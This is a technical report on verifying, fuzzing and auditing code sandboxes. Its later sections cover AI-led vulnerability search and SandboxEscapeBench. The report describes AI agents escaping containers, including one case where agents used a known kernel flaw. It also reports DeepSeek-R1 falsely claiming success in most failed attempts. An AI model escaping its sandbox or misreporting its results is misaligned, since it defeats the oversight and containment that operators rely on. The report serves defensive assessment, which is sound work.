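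For a virtual device, the harness imitates a hostile guest. Cloud Hypervisor's disk harness uses the first four bytes of each input to configure the request queue and copies the rest into 256 megabytes of simulated guest memory. It then signals that requests are waiting, starts the disk device, and waits for it to finish.

Devices keep state from earlier requests, so a failure can depend on an input the fuzzer sent thousands of runs earlier. Cloud Hypervisor's harness creates a new disk device for every input. QEMU's disk harness forks (copies the running process) so that each input starts from the same state. In 2020, QEMU's developers described a generic fuzzer that needs no device-specific code and had already led to about 50 bug reports.

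A WebAssembly compiler rejects nearly all random bytes immediately, so the fuzzer has to generate valid programs, as Csmith does for C. The most dangerous fault is a missing bounds check, which lets the compiled program access memory outside its block. The compiler still runs normally when it leaves out the check, and a sanitizer on the compiler can't detect the fault because the compiler itself has made no memory error.

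### A second implementation as judge

Differential fuzzing runs two implementations on the same generated inputs and compares their behavior. Cedar's developers use it to check their policy engine against its formal model. For a WebAssembly compiler, the second implementation can be a simple interpreter that executes the program one instruction at a time. The fuzzer compares the results, the final contents of memory, and whether each run stopped with an error. WebAssembly leaves a few details open, such as the exact bits that represent an invalid number (NaN), so the comparison has to ignore differences in those details.

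The same technique finds wrong decisions in a mediator, such as accepting /work-old/passwords. An ordinary fuzzer would miss these errors because they don't cause a crash. If no second implementation exists, the tester can add assertions to the harness, which Aniszczyk and colleagues recommend for complex code in any language. For the toy mediator, the harness could place a file with a unique marker outside the workspace and report a failure whenever the marker appears in a reply.

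A difference between the two implementations shows that at least one is wrong, but a person has to work out which. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both may contain the same mistake, as when Lean's kernel and an independent checker accepted the same false proof. Different people should therefore write the second implementation, working from the specification rather than the first implementation's code.

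### What engine developers fuzz in public

Andronchik and Lokhmakov surveyed the public fuzzing of five engines and the Linux kernel on 21 May 2026. The Cloud Hypervisor row also includes evidence from the project's own records and OSS-Fuzz.

| Software | Public fuzzing | How it runs |
|---|---|---|
| gVisor | syzkaller, and a library for fuzzing system-call filters | Continuously, with a public dashboard; also a short syzkaller test in the release process |
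| Linux kernel | syzkaller, with several sanitizers | Continuously, with a public dashboard |
| Cloud Hypervisor | 18 targets for devices, disk formats and other parts | The project's own checks compile them without running them; OSS-Fuzz has also run targets |
| runc | Two targets | OSS-Fuzz only |
| Firecracker | None, but a build option helps outside fuzzers | No public runs |
| libkrun | None | No public runs |

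Cloud Hypervisor takes part in OSS-Fuzz, although Andronchik and Lokhmakov place it among the projects without continuous fuzzing. They are right about the project's own checks, where an automatic job called "Cargo Fuzz Build" only compiles the fuzz targets for each proposed change. But OSS-Fuzz was running at least one of those targets, since Cloud Hypervisor (2023) fixed an endless loop that OSS-Fuzz had reported in it. The loop occurred because the harness lacked the component that would normally end it, so a guest could not exploit it.

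A change to OSS-Fuzz's build settings, *cloud-hypervisor* (Liu, 2025), then made the service collect all of the project's targets automatically, and OSS-Fuzz merged it on 15 January 2025. None of this proves that the targets were still running in May 2026. External fuzzing can stop without the project noticing, and Liu found that Cloud Hypervisor's own checks could not catch one failure in OSS-Fuzz's separate build.

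Andronchik and Lokhmakov also conclude that none of the microVM engines they studied has a continuous public fuzzer, but the OSS-Fuzz records cast doubt on this. The virtual machine monitor crosvm, from Google's ChromeOS project, was not in their sample but certainly has one. OSS-Fuzz tests each change after the developers add it to the main version and files a bug if it finds a new problem.

What the targets test matters more than how many there are. Judging by their names, runc's two targets read user records and JSON, a common text format for settings. The runc flaws of November 2025 were races over files and mounts during container set-up, so running these two targets for longer would probably not have found them. Code coverage percentages aren't enough to judge the fuzzing either, because different fuzzers measure coverage differently.

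Andronchik and Lokhmakov were surprised that Firecracker's row was empty, because they had expected to find fuzz targets in its repository and a project in OSS-Fuzz. They found only an option that makes Firecracker behave predictably, for example by fixing a number that normally varies between network connections. Fuzzing requires this predictability because random variation can look like newly reached code and makes failures hard to repeat. Predictable behavior would be a weakness in production, and Firecracker's documentation warns against using the option there.

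The option and the Kani work both suggest that somebody fuzzes Firecracker. In the Kani work, Delmas and colleagues list fuzzing among the methods that had missed two Firecracker bugs. AWS may fuzz it extensively, and Google and Meta may do more fuzzing on gVisor and Cloud Hypervisor than is public. The table therefore shows only the minimum fuzzing each engine gets. It will also go out of date, so a builder should check the engine's current repository and OSS-Fuzz's records before relying on it.

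### The use-after-free in Cloud Hypervisor's disk

Having a fuzz target does not guarantee that fuzzing will find a device's bugs. CVE-2026-45782, the Cloud Hypervisor bug from the previous section, was in the disk device, which had a fuzz target. But the security team of Qubes OS, an operating system that isolates programs in virtual machines, found the bug through a manual audit.

Cloud Hypervisor can process disk requests asynchronously. It hands a request to the host's kernel, continues with other work, and cleans up when the kernel reports completion. Some requests need a temporary buffer, which the kernel reads or fills while it works. Cloud Hypervisor matched each completion to its request using a number that the guest controls. A hostile guest could make it confuse two requests and free a buffer that the kernel was still using.

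The kernel still had access to the freed memory and could corrupt whatever the program had stored there. The project warned in its advisory that an attacker could turn this into a full escape to the host. NIST lists every version from 21.0 to just before 51.2 as affected. The project released the fix in versions 51.2 and 52.0 on 14 May 2026.

The existing fuzzing target probably could not have reached the bug. The bug needs several unfinished requests at the same time, but in a copy of the target from September 2024, the harness attaches the disk to a file that it reads and writes synchronously, so each operation finishes before the next begins. Unless the developers changed the harness later, it could have run for years without finding the bug. Andronchik and Lokhmakov argue instead that the target could have reached the bug and that the project missed it by compiling the targets without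 running them.

Switching the harness to asynchronous disk access would help but might not be enough. The fault appears only if the kernel completes requests in a particular order, which the input doesn't fully control. AddressSanitizer may also miss the harmful access, because it checks accesses by the program and this one comes from the kernel. A good harness would replace the kernel's part with a simulated disk that lets the fuzzer choose the completion order and checks that each buffer still exists.

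An asynchronous harness is possible, since ChromiumOS's disk target for crosvm uses the asynchronous version of the device. The crosvm and Cloud Hypervisor harnesses both carry a ChromiumOS copyright notice from 2018, but Cloud Hypervisor's harness and default disk code had diverged. Cloud Hypervisor's version 52.0 also added asynchronous access for another disk format and selects it automatically where the host supports it. Each such change should prompt a check that the targets still exercise the code that customers run.

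### Why five CVEs without a fuzzer prove little

Andronchik and Lokhmakov traced the discovery of five CVEs, three in gVisor and the two in Cloud Hypervisor, and found no evidence that a fuzzer had found any of them. They credit the disk bug to the Qubes audit, at least one gVisor flaw to academic researchers, and most of the others to internal review.

An ordinary fuzzer would very likely have missed four of the five bugs, because they can occur without a crash or memory error. Two involve predictable random numbers, one involves the handling of file privileges, and one let a guest read files from the host. Only the fifth, the disk bug, is a kind of fault that sanitizers are designed to detect.

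The list also leaves out most of the bugs that fuzzers find. gVisor's developers usually fix a bug before assigning it a CVE. For its four CVEs since 2023, the fixed release came 165 to 458 days before the CVE. If syzkaller finds a bug and the developers quietly fix it, that bug may never get a CVE. The sample therefore over-represents bugs that fuzzers missed or that somebody else found first. Even when a fuzzer found the bug, the message accompanying the fix often doesn't mention the fuzzer.

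Five cases would be too few even without this bias. If fuzzers had found 45 per cent of all such bugs, a random sample of five would still contain no fuzzer-found bugs about one time in 20. A fair test would count every bug that each method found, with or without a CVE. gVisor's public dashboard is a better starting point for that count than the CVE list.

### Estimating what remains

A fuzzer that has run for a week without a crash may have found everything it can, or it may be about to find a bug. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) compares this to a biologist collecting animals and estimating how many species remain undiscovered. Each run of the program corresponds to an animal, and the run's path through the code corresponds to the animal's species.

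The Good-Turing method estimates the probability that the next run will take a new path. It needs only the number of runs, n, and the number of paths that exactly one run has taken, f₁:

U ≈ f₁ / n

To see why, imagine shuffling the n completed runs into a random order. The last run takes a new path only if no other run took the same one. Exactly f₁ of the n runs meet this condition, so the probability is f₁ / n. For large n, the next run has almost the same probability of taking a new path.

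Suppose a builder has fuzzed the toy mediator's parser a billion times and has seen five paths exactly once each. Then U is about 5 in a billion, so a new path should appear about once in 200 million runs. At 100,000 runs a second, that is about one new path every 33 minutes.

This rate applies only to the near future. It comes to about 43 new paths a day, but the actual number should be lower because the fuzzer tends to find the easier paths first. If the inputs keep coming from the same distribution, the expected rate can only fall.

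*STADS* compares the Good-Turing estimate with simpler estimates based on how many inputs the latest discovery, or the latest 11 discoveries, took, and finds the simpler ones unreliable. The Good-Turing estimate uses all the runs, so one lucky discovery changes it much less.

The estimate is an approximate upper limit on the chance that the next run reveals a bug that always shows up as a new path, because such a bug can't be more likely than a new path. In *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), Böhme proposes that certifiers set a maximum for this remaining risk. The toy parser would fail with a limit of one in a billion, because it has five rare paths and the limit allows only one. He also suggests predicting how far the risk would fall with more testing, which could help a builder decide when to stop.

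### What the estimate leaves out

Böhme's estimate applies to an attacker whose resources and fuzzer are no better than the assessor's. A real attacker can read the engine's source code and construct an input deliberately. Suppose a dangerous branch runs only when an eight-byte field has one particular value. A random guess would succeed about once in 18 billion billion tries, but someone who has read the comparison in the code can supply the value on the first try. The Qubes audit also didn't depend on how often a fuzzer would have produced the right input.

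Coverage-guided fuzzing also violates the assumption that every run draws from the same distribution. When the fuzzer finds a new path, it starts to mutate the input that reached it, which makes nearby paths much more likely. An estimate made before the discovery can then be too low. The problem is worst early in the run, when the fuzzer is still adding many inputs to its corpus.

The harness also limits the estimate. Cloud Hypervisor's disk target could have reached a U near zero while its asynchronous code remained untested, because no input reached that code. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) addresses the related problem of estimating how much code a fuzzer could ever reach. Static analysis can't determine this for real programs, so the true amount is usually unknown. The paper proposes testing the estimators on artificial programs where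 the amount is known, and checking whether their results change with the unit of sampling.

Finally, the method counts new execution paths, but a policy violation can occur on one the fuzzer has already taken. The faulty file-path check runs the same code for /work-old/passwords as for /work/sales.csv. The fuzzer may run that code a million times, opening a forbidden file each time, and the estimate will still count the execution path as thoroughly explored.

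OSV's *CVE-2026-27211* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes a Cloud Hypervisor flaw that let a guest obtain any host file the Cloud Hypervisor process had permission to read. The process was opening files as usual, so no sanitizer would have reported an error. A fuzzer could have found the flaw only with an assertion about which files the process may open.

A builder should therefore report U with the harness, the number of runs and the faults the test could detect. "No crash in a billion runs" is evidence about crashes in the code the harness reaches. The builder should not present U as the probability that an attacker will escape.

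### Language models and stronger fuzzers

Language models can help with the part of fuzzing that takes the most expert work. syzkaller can test a call properly only if someone has described it in syzlang, and writing descriptions requires detailed knowledge of the kernel. *KernelGPT*, a 2025 conference paper, has a language model read the kernel's source code and write the descriptions. These are meant to be readable, because syzkaller's developers need to check and maintain them. Earlier automatic methods had difficulty producing readable descriptions.

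Andronchik and Lokhmakov report that *KernelGPT* used GPT-4 to produce 532 new descriptions, adding 13.6 per cent to the 3,903 that syzkaller already had. With them, the fuzzer found 24 previously unknown bugs, 11 of which received CVEs. A wrong description from the model may waste computing time or leave a call poorly tested, but a crash that the fuzzer can reproduce is real whoever wrote the description. By contrast, a specification that is too weak can make a proof appear to guarantee more than it does.

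More recent systems let a model run the whole fuzzing campaign. The Claude agent found the memory error in Lean's runtime this way while fuzzing lean-zip. This was a single campaign with no human comparison, so we can't tell whether the agent was better than an experienced tester or only cheaper.

Fuzzers are also improving without language models. Andronchik and Lokhmakov cite three examples:

- Psyzkaller, from 2025, favours sequences of calls that depend on one another. It caused 110 to 187 per cent more crashes than syzkaller, although it reached only 4.6 to 7 per cent more branches.
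- SyzParam, also from 2025, varies the settings of device drivers as well as the calls. It covered about a third more code connections across eight drivers and found 30 bugs.
- G-Fuzz, from 2024, directs its inputs towards chosen places in gVisor's code. In the best case, it was 131 times as fast as syzkaller.

These results weaken any old estimate of remaining risk, because Böhme's calculation excludes an attacker with a more efficient fuzzer. A builder who calculated U with syzkaller in 2024 can't apply it to an attacker who uses G-Fuzz or model-written descriptions today. The builder should repeat the campaign with each substantially better tool, starting from the existing corpus, and recalculate U from the new runs. The first days with a new tool are likely to produce the most discoveries, so the builder should run it even if the old tool has found nothing new for a long time.

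## Auditing code, configuration and patches

A fuzzer tests only the code its harness reaches. It can't reveal that a product starts every sandbox without a system-call filter, or that the engine is more than a year old. Finding such problems takes an audit, in which people inspect the installed sandbox against its design and against the known flaws in its parts. An auditor can work in this order:

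1. Compare the deployment with its design.
2. Measure what the untrusted code can reach.
3. Review the riskiest code.
4. Attempt to escape.
5. Check that fixes arrive.

The early steps take little effort and make the later ones more useful. A wrong setting can expose code that the design keeps out of reach, so the auditor needs to know the actual settings before choosing which code to review. Trying to escape from a badly configured sandbox will probably reveal only the bad setting.

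### Comparing the deployment with its design

The auditor starts a sandbox exactly as a customer would and tests each deployment condition in the inventory of what a proof assumes. For the toy mediator, a request for a file outside the workspace, a direct connection to any address, and any request after N allowed ones should all fail. The auditor also lists the folders, devices and network services available inside the sandbox, and asks the operator to explain any that the design doesn't mention.

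Reading the engine's documentation isn't enough, because the product built around an engine can switch its protections off. In their study of five products, Andronchik and Lokhmakov looked for seven protections that Linux offers:

- the seccomp system-call filter
- AppArmor and SELinux, two systems that restrict which files and functions a program may use
- user namespaces, which can give root inside a container only an ordinary user's rights on the host
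- dropped capabilities, which means giving up some of the separate rights that make up root's power
- no_new_privs, a flag that stops a program from gaining rights by starting another program
- a limit on the number of processes

The container engine runc supports all seven. Daytona, which uses runc, always requests a "privileged" container. This setting disables the system-call filter and AppArmor, rules out user namespaces and leaves no_new_privs off. The process limit is also missing because Daytona never passes one to runc.

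An operator can't restore any of these five protections without changing Daytona's source code. Adding a process limit would be a small change. Restoring the other four would take a larger one, because the program that starts the containers relies on the privileged setting. If an operator's design relied on the system-call filter and code escaped because the filter was missing, the cause would be faulty configuration, not a bug in runc or the kernel.

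The other products let the operator add more protections. gVisor blocked only AppArmor, and the three microVM products blocked none. But Andronchik and Lokhmakov inferred this from source code and did not test whether each engine still works with each protection added. User namespaces, for example, might stop a virtual machine monitor from using KVM.

Live checks can also mislead if they are incomplete. In a product called arrakis, the main thread of the Cloud Hypervisor engine had no system-call filter, but the other 32 threads did. An auditor who checked only the main thread would have reported the product as unfiltered. In Daytona, a probe failed to open 21 of the 25 device files it tried, although privileged containers normally get access to devices. The auditor should therefore record what a live sandbox permits as well as how it is configured.

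### Measuring what the code can reach

Andronchik and Lokhmakov ran the same probes in all five products, with default settings on one machine. The table shows three of their measurements.

| Product and engine | System calls the engine's filter allows | Risky kernel features reachable, of 14 | Host details leaked, of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | 84 | 5 | 2 |
| e2b, on Firecracker | 55 | 7 | 0 |
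| microsandbox, on libkrun | No filter | 11 | 0 |
| Daytona, on runc | No filter | 11 | 10 |
| arrakis, on Cloud Hypervisor | Filter on 32 of 33 threads, size unknown | 12 | 1 |

The filter limits which system calls an attacker can make to the host after taking over the engine. Firecracker used only 13 calls in the earlier trace, but an attacker in control of it could use all 55 that its filter allows. Both filters in the table are much stricter than Docker's default, which allows 361 calls unconditionally.

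The 14 risky features are nine system calls, three device files and two kernel settings that a program might be able to write. Each is associated with a known kind of attack on the kernel or containers. For example, io_uring, an interface for asynchronous input and output, has had several use-after-free bugs.

A reachable feature is not necessarily exploitable. The probe shows only that a kernel accepted the request and passed it to the code responsible. An attacker also needs a flaw in the running version of that code and a way past any remaining defences. If the running kernel includes fixes for every known io_uring bug, an attacker may be able to reach io_uring but have no flaw to exploit. Blocking the feature still helps because it also protects against undiscovered bugs.

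The counts are hard to compare across engine classes. Daytona and microsandbox both score 11, but Daytona's features are in the host's kernel, while most of microsandbox's are in the guest's kernel. Andronchik and Lokhmakov attribute e2b's low count to Firecracker's filter. The way e2b builds its guest kernel is a more likely explanation, because the filter restricts the monitor's calls to the host, not a guest program's calls to its own kernel. The count works better for comparing two versions of the same product.

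In arrakis, a guest program could open /dev/kvm, the device for creating virtual machines, and three harmless queries to it returned genuine answers. Running one virtual machine inside another makes the host's KVM do extra work, which exposes more of the host's kernel to the guest. Andronchik and Lokhmakov did not try to create a virtual machine, and they don't know whether the developers intended to allow it. They planned to notify the developers before publishing.

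The last column concerns secrecy. Code in Daytona could read the host's exact kernel version, which helps an attacker choose among publicly known flaws. It could also read the serial numbers of the host's disks, which identify the machine. gVisor revealed the host's total memory and the product name stored in its firmware, and arrakis revealed the processor model. An operator whose policy covers only files and network connections might accept such leaks, but should state this in the policy.

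### AI-led reviews of the riskiest code

Reviewers can use the measurements to identify which components hostile code can reach. Within those components, the first code to read is code that interprets the guest's data, contains unsafe blocks, or is covered by neither the proof nor the fuzzing. Careful reading can find bugs that fuzzers miss, as the Qubes audit of Cloud Hypervisor showed. In 2026, developers began using language models for much of this reading.

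#### Wasmtime

Wasmtime is a WebAssembly runtime, written in Rust, whose compilers enforce the sandbox. Its developers spent three weeks using language models to search it for vulnerabilities, and Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) describes the results. They published 12 advisories that day, three times as many as in all of 2025, and 11 of them came from this search. Two flaws were critical because they might have let a program access memory outside its sandbox.

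These 11 bugs are confirmed, because the search tools had to reproduce each suspected flaw and the developers fixed them all and published them as CVEs. Six were in Wasmtime's two main compilers, Winch and Cranelift, and three were in code that passes text between program components. Neither critical flaw affected Cranelift on x86-64 processors, the combination that production systems have used most.

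One critical flaw was in Cranelift's rules for choosing machine instructions on 64-bit Arm processors. Researchers had formally verified Cranelift's rules, but the bug entered with version 32.0.0 and nobody had updated the formal model since. Once the developers updated it, the verifier reported the same bug, so an up-to-date model could have caught it earlier. Amazon Web Services described the same drift between code and TLA+ models.

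The search also exposed gaps in the fuzzing. Wasmtime's fuzzer checked that valid text passed correctly between components, but it never tried invalid text. The developers think a harness for invalid text could have found all three text-handling flaws. They also had no continuous fuzzing on 64-bit Arm, because OSS-Fuzz offers no such machines. They don't know whether continuous fuzzing would have found the flaws there.

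Most of the discoveries came in the first week, and the search found no new security flaws after the second, but this does not show that few remained. Wasmtime released another security fix, rated moderate, three weeks later (Crichton, 2026, *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-04-30*), and one rated high in May (Crichton, 2026, *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-05-21*). The May fix went into version lines 24 and 36, which both existed before the April search, so the search probably missed that flaw.

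#### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic made much larger claims about Claude Mythos Preview, a language model it announced on 7 April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, though outsiders could check only a few of them at the time.

| Finding | Evidence in April 2026 |
|---|---|
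| A 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash computers running OpenBSD | Patched and described in detail |
| A 17-year-old flaw that let an attacker take over FreeBSD file servers | Public, as CVE-2026-4747 |
| Three flaws in FFmpeg, a video library | Fixed in version 8.1 |
| An out-of-bounds write in a virtual machine monitor | Unpatched, and the project is unnamed |
| 198 reports that human experts reviewed | The experts chose exactly the model's severity rating for 89 per cent |
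| Thousands more flaws of high or critical severity | Anthropic's own count, with severity ratings mostly from the model |

The most relevant finding for sandboxes is a flaw in the virtual machine monitor, which Carlini and colleagues describe as memory-safe and in production use. An unsafe operation let a malicious guest write out of bounds in the host process's memory. A guest could easily use this to cause a crash, but Mythos Preview did not manage to turn it into a working escape.

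This may be CVE-2026-5747, the out-of-bounds write in Firecracker described earlier. AWS disclosed that flaw on the same day, and GCVE, a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, credits Anthropic with finding it. But Carlini and colleagues call their flaw unpatched, whereas AWS released a fix for the Firecracker flaw that day, so the match is only a guess.

The 89 per cent agreement between the experts and the model is encouraging, but it may not hold for the other reports, because Anthropic hired the experts and sent them the most severe ones. More than 99 per cent of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic withheld the details. For some flaws it published a cryptographic fingerprint of the hidden report. Readers will later be able to use the fingerprint to confirm that Anthropic had the report in April, but not to check whether the report is correct.

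Anthropic also has a commercial interest in its model looking capable. The Wasmtime advisories are better evidence that AI-led review finds serious flaws in well-tested sandbox code, because the software's own maintainers confirmed them. But the Bytecode Alliance does not name the models it used, so its results aren't evidence of what Mythos Preview in particular can do.

### Testing by attempted escape

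*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) introduces SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that measures how well AI agents break out of containers. The researchers, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, put each container inside a virtual machine to confine any agent that escaped. An agent succeeded only if it returned a secret text stored outside the container.

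The benchmark has 18 scenarios, each with a known weakness that the researchers planted deliberately. Six concern the kernel, eight concern the container runtime and its settings, and four concern orchestration software, which manages groups of containers. An expert rated each scenario's difficulty from 1 to 5.

In the first results, from March 2026, the leading models usually solved levels 1 and 2, which include privileged containers and access to Docker's control service. These are the kinds of mistake described earlier for Daytona and the coding tools. At level 3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts. No model solved anything at level 4 or 5.

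Those results were out of date within two months. The researchers tested newer models and found that Mythos Preview solved every scenario at least once in five attempts. The table gives failures for the newer models, and the success rates are estimates that assume each model made all 90 planned attempts.

| Model | Failed attempts | Failures in which the sandbox crashed | Estimated success rate |
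|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 14 | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 30 | 19 | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31 | 20 | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 32 | 15 | 64% |

In every attempt that Mythos Preview failed, the agent had crashed its own sandbox and could not continue. Counting a crash as a failure is reasonable, because it would also stop a real attacker and operators would probably notice it. But a low success rate on the hardest scenarios may then reflect clumsy attacks more than strong containment.

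The newer models could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, compared with 2.5 million for the older ones. Success rates generally rose with the budget, so the larger budget may explain part of the improvement. The weaknesses were also public, so they could have appeared in a model's training data. Help Net Security's *Breaking out* reports that the AI Security Institute keeps a private set of scenarios for its own evaluations.

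A perfect score on this benchmark shows that operators should expect a capable agent to find and use a known weakness left in place. This does not mean that a model can escape from every container, because each scenario contains a weakness, nobody monitors the agent, and the benchmark does not include gVisor or microVMs. Marchand and colleagues recommend treating ordinary Docker isolation as insufficient by default, and they cite advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to use a hypervisor as the minimum.

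The benchmark's development supports testing this way. Agents found four ways out that the researchers had not planned, including two that used default login credentials on the surrounding virtual machine. Reviewing only the container would not have revealed those credentials.

An auditor who copies the method should also copy the secret text, because a model's own account of success is unreliable. DeepSeek-R1 falsely claimed success in 87 per cent of its failed attempts. The auditor should also check why an attempt failed. GPT-5.2 gave up before using its budget in 92 per cent of its failures, often objecting that it lacked authorisation. An attempt that ends for such a reason gives little evidence that the sandbox is strong. The auditor should make several attempts with a large budget, which many operators can afford, since many of the original attempts cost about a dollar each.

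### Checking that fixes arrive

Under coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the developers privately, and the developers publish the flaw and the fix together. For Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor and runc, the median delay between the advisory and a fixed release was zero days. Andronchik and Lokhmakov point out that this results from the procedure and doesn't measure how quickly the developers work, because the delay is counted from publication. gVisor's developers usually release fixes long before the CVE appears.

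Wasmtime's developers also warn users before a security release. On 6 April, *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-04-09* (Crichton, 2026) announced that a critical fix was coming but did not describe the flaw, which gave operators three days to prepare while revealing very little to attackers.

The longer delays occur between the engine's developers and the people who run it. A product usually pins its engine to one version, so customers get a newer engine only when the product's developers change that version. The table shows the situation around 21 May 2026.

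| Product | Engine updates | Published engine flaws still open by default |
|---|---|---|
| arrakis | No change for 471 days | CVE-2026-27211 for at least 90 days, CVE-2026-45782 for at least 7 |
| e2b, on the operator's own machines | No change for 399 days | CVE-2026-5747 for at least 44 days |
| e2b, in the company's cloud | Not public | Unknown |
| microsandbox | Every one to three months | None published for libkrun |
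| gVisor | Follows the newest release | None in the study |
| Daytona | Arrive with Docker | None in the study |

The 471 days for arrakis are the time since its developers last changed the engine's version, a period in which Cloud Hypervisor published 12 releases. The first fix in the study that arrakis missed came out on 20 February 2026, so its customers had been exposed to a published flaw for only about three months of that period. For e2b, exposure also depends on whether the product turns on Firecracker's PCI option, because CVE-2026-5747 affects only that option.

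A product with weak isolation can still receive security fixes promptly. Daytona has the weakest isolation of the five products but receives runc's fixes through Docker. An operator who installed Ubuntu 24.04's standard runc package instead would not have received fixes for the three flaws of November 2025, because Ubuntu judged the changes too intrusive for that package. The auditor therefore has to check which version of the program is running, including in sandboxes that started before the last update.

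#### Why delay matters more now

A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, but they still need time to build a working attack, which used to give operators some time to install the fix. AI systems are shortening that time. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known memory flaws in the Linux kernel from 2024 and 2025. It selected 40 as potentially exploitable, and more than half of its attempts to gain higher privileges with them succeeded. Expert testers told the model's developer that some of the other attacks it produced in hours would have taken them weeks.

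The improvement was also sudden. In several hundred attempts on flaws in the Firefox browser, Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working attacks, while Mythos Preview produced 181 in a repeat of the experiment. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, call this ability a "step-change" over earlier models. All these figures come from Anthropic, but SandboxEscapeBench supports the same conclusion, since its scenarios also consist of known weaknesses.

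Containers are the most exposed type of sandbox. Mythos Preview found Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger from another machine, but it failed to exploit any of them. It did exploit several flaws that require the attacker to be running a program on the machine already, as code in a container is. The attacker may also be the AI system inside the sandbox, as when OpenAI's agents used a publicly known kernel flaw to escape a container.

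New versions can introduce vulnerabilities, so the newest one isn't always the best choice. One of Wasmtime's 12 advisories concerned a flaw that affected only the latest release, and the critical bug on Arm had arrived with a new version too. Wasmtime also published fixes for older version lines, so an operator can stay on a supported older line and install its security releases at once. This avoids many new bugs while still fixing known ones.

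### Coverage, cost and age

An audit can find problems that no proof or fuzzer would have covered, such as Daytona's privileged setting or arrakis's old engine. It can also find flaws that years of testing missed. One of the FFmpeg flaws was 16 years old, even though people have fuzzed FFmpeg heavily.

Every audit covers only part of a system. Wasmtime's developers concentrated on the compilers and the runtime's unsafe code, so their results are weaker evidence about the rest. Andronchik and Lokhmakov could not test SELinux because their machine used AppArmor. An audit report should therefore list what the auditors examined and what they left out, because a finding of no flaws applies only to what they examined.

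The computing cost is modest for a company. Anthropic spent less than $20,000 on a thousand runs over OpenBSD and about $10,000 on several hundred over FFmpeg. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

Human time is harder to reduce. A sanitizer can confirm a memory error automatically, and all 112 bugs that an earlier Anthropic model reported in Firefox were real. No such tool exists for logic flaws, so a person has to decide whether the behaviour violates the policy. Reports of logic flaws therefore tend to take the most work to confirm, but they also tend to be the most valuable results of an audit because fuzzers usually miss these flaws.

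Audit results also go out of date. Wasmtime's developers now plan to search their code for bugs continuously with language models, and to require such a search for every new feature with the highest level of support. They also plan to run Cranelift's verification on every change to its rules. A sandbox operator can't repeat a full audit that often, but each step has a natural occasion for repeating it.

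| Step | When to repeat it |
|---|---|
| Compare the deployment with its design | After every change to the settings, the sandbox image or the product's version |
| Measure what the code can reach | After every change to the engine, the host kernel or the guest kernel |
| Review the riskiest code | When that code changes, or when a much better review tool appears |
| Attempt to escape | Before a more capable model runs in the sandbox, and after major changes to the sandbox |
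| Check that fixes arrive | Every day, automatically |

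## Judging a claim that a sandbox is verified

A supplier who calls a sandbox "verified" may have proved a design, checked a few functions, or used a solver to check some of the arithmetic. An assessor can find out which by asking five questions. The first four are about how much the proof covers, and the fifth is about how much to trust it.

### Five questions for the supplier

1. Which property did the proof establish? For a sandbox, it should be a policy about outside effects, like the example mediator's three rules. If it is something else, such as the absence of memory errors, the assessor should drop the whole claim of containment and record a claim about bugs instead.
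2. What is the proof about? If it is about a model, the assessor should keep the claim about the design and drop everything about the program. A proof about source code still leaves out the compiler, and a proof about the binary covers the compiler's work too. If only some functions have proofs, the claim shrinks to those functions.
3. What does the proof assume? The trust inventory should answer this. An assumption that somebody checks regularly costs the claim little. If nobody checks it, that part of the claim becomes an "if". If hostile code could make it false, as with the assumption that a package proxy behaves correctly, the assessor should discount every effect that passes through that component.
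4. Which version and configuration does it cover? After an update, the claim lapses for the changed code and everything that relies on it until somebody reruns the proof. If a setting contradicts a condition of the theorem, nothing remains of the claim until the operator corrects it.
5. Who checked it? If nobody outside the company has seen the proof, its scope stays the same, but the assessor has only the supplier's word for it. Rerunning a proof guards against a false report of success. It does not reveal a weak specification, so an outsider has to read that as well.

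The order saves work, because a wrong answer to the first question makes the rest irrelevant to containment.

### The COBALT paper

In a test that became public in April 2026, Anthropic told a Claude Mythos model to try to break out of its sandbox, and the model succeeded. Blain (2026) responds in *Mythos and the Unverified Cage* with COBALT, a tool from his own company. In the subtitle, he promises "Pre-Deployment Verification for Frontier-Model Sandbox Infrastructure".

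COBALT finds arithmetic in C or C++ source code that might go wrong, turns each case into a formula, and uses the solver z3 to look for inputs that cause an error. Suppose a program reserves memory for n records of 16 bytes each and stores the total size as a 32-bit number. When n is 572,662,302, the records need about 9.2 billion bytes, but the total wraps round and the program reserves only about 573 million. Later writes can then run past the end of the reserved memory. If the programmer limits n to 268,435,455, z3 proves that no allowed value of n makes the total wrap round, so this one multiplication is safe.

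The property is therefore the absence of certain arithmetic errors, not containment. Blain reduces each case to a formula of a few lines instead of analyzing the whole program. He acknowledges that checks elsewhere in the program may make a reported error unreachable, but he did not measure how often that happens.

The four case studies are two NASA frameworks for flight software, the cryptographic library wolfSSL, and Mosquitto, a server that passes messages between devices. None of them is a sandbox, and the results apply to the code as it stood on particular dates in March and April 2026.

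One of the reported proofs is vacuous, like PocketFlow's rule. COBALT found that a left shift in wolfSSL could overflow a signed number, and Blain presents a proof that converting the number to an unsigned type first removes the problem. But the formula tests whether a 32-bit number can exceed 4,294,967,295, the largest 32-bit number. None can, so the solver would have given the same answer for the code before the fix. The repair works because the C language defines the result of shifting an unsigned number, which the formula does not express.

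On the last question, the paper does better than many suppliers because it prints the formulas, which anyone can run with free software. A wolfSSL developer confirmed the wolfSSL finding on the day of the report, and the project merged a fix but did not confirm any effect on security. The Eclipse Foundation's security team acknowledged the Mosquitto finding. Blain writes that the receiving teams acknowledged every report, but his table lists the two NASA findings only as disclosed.

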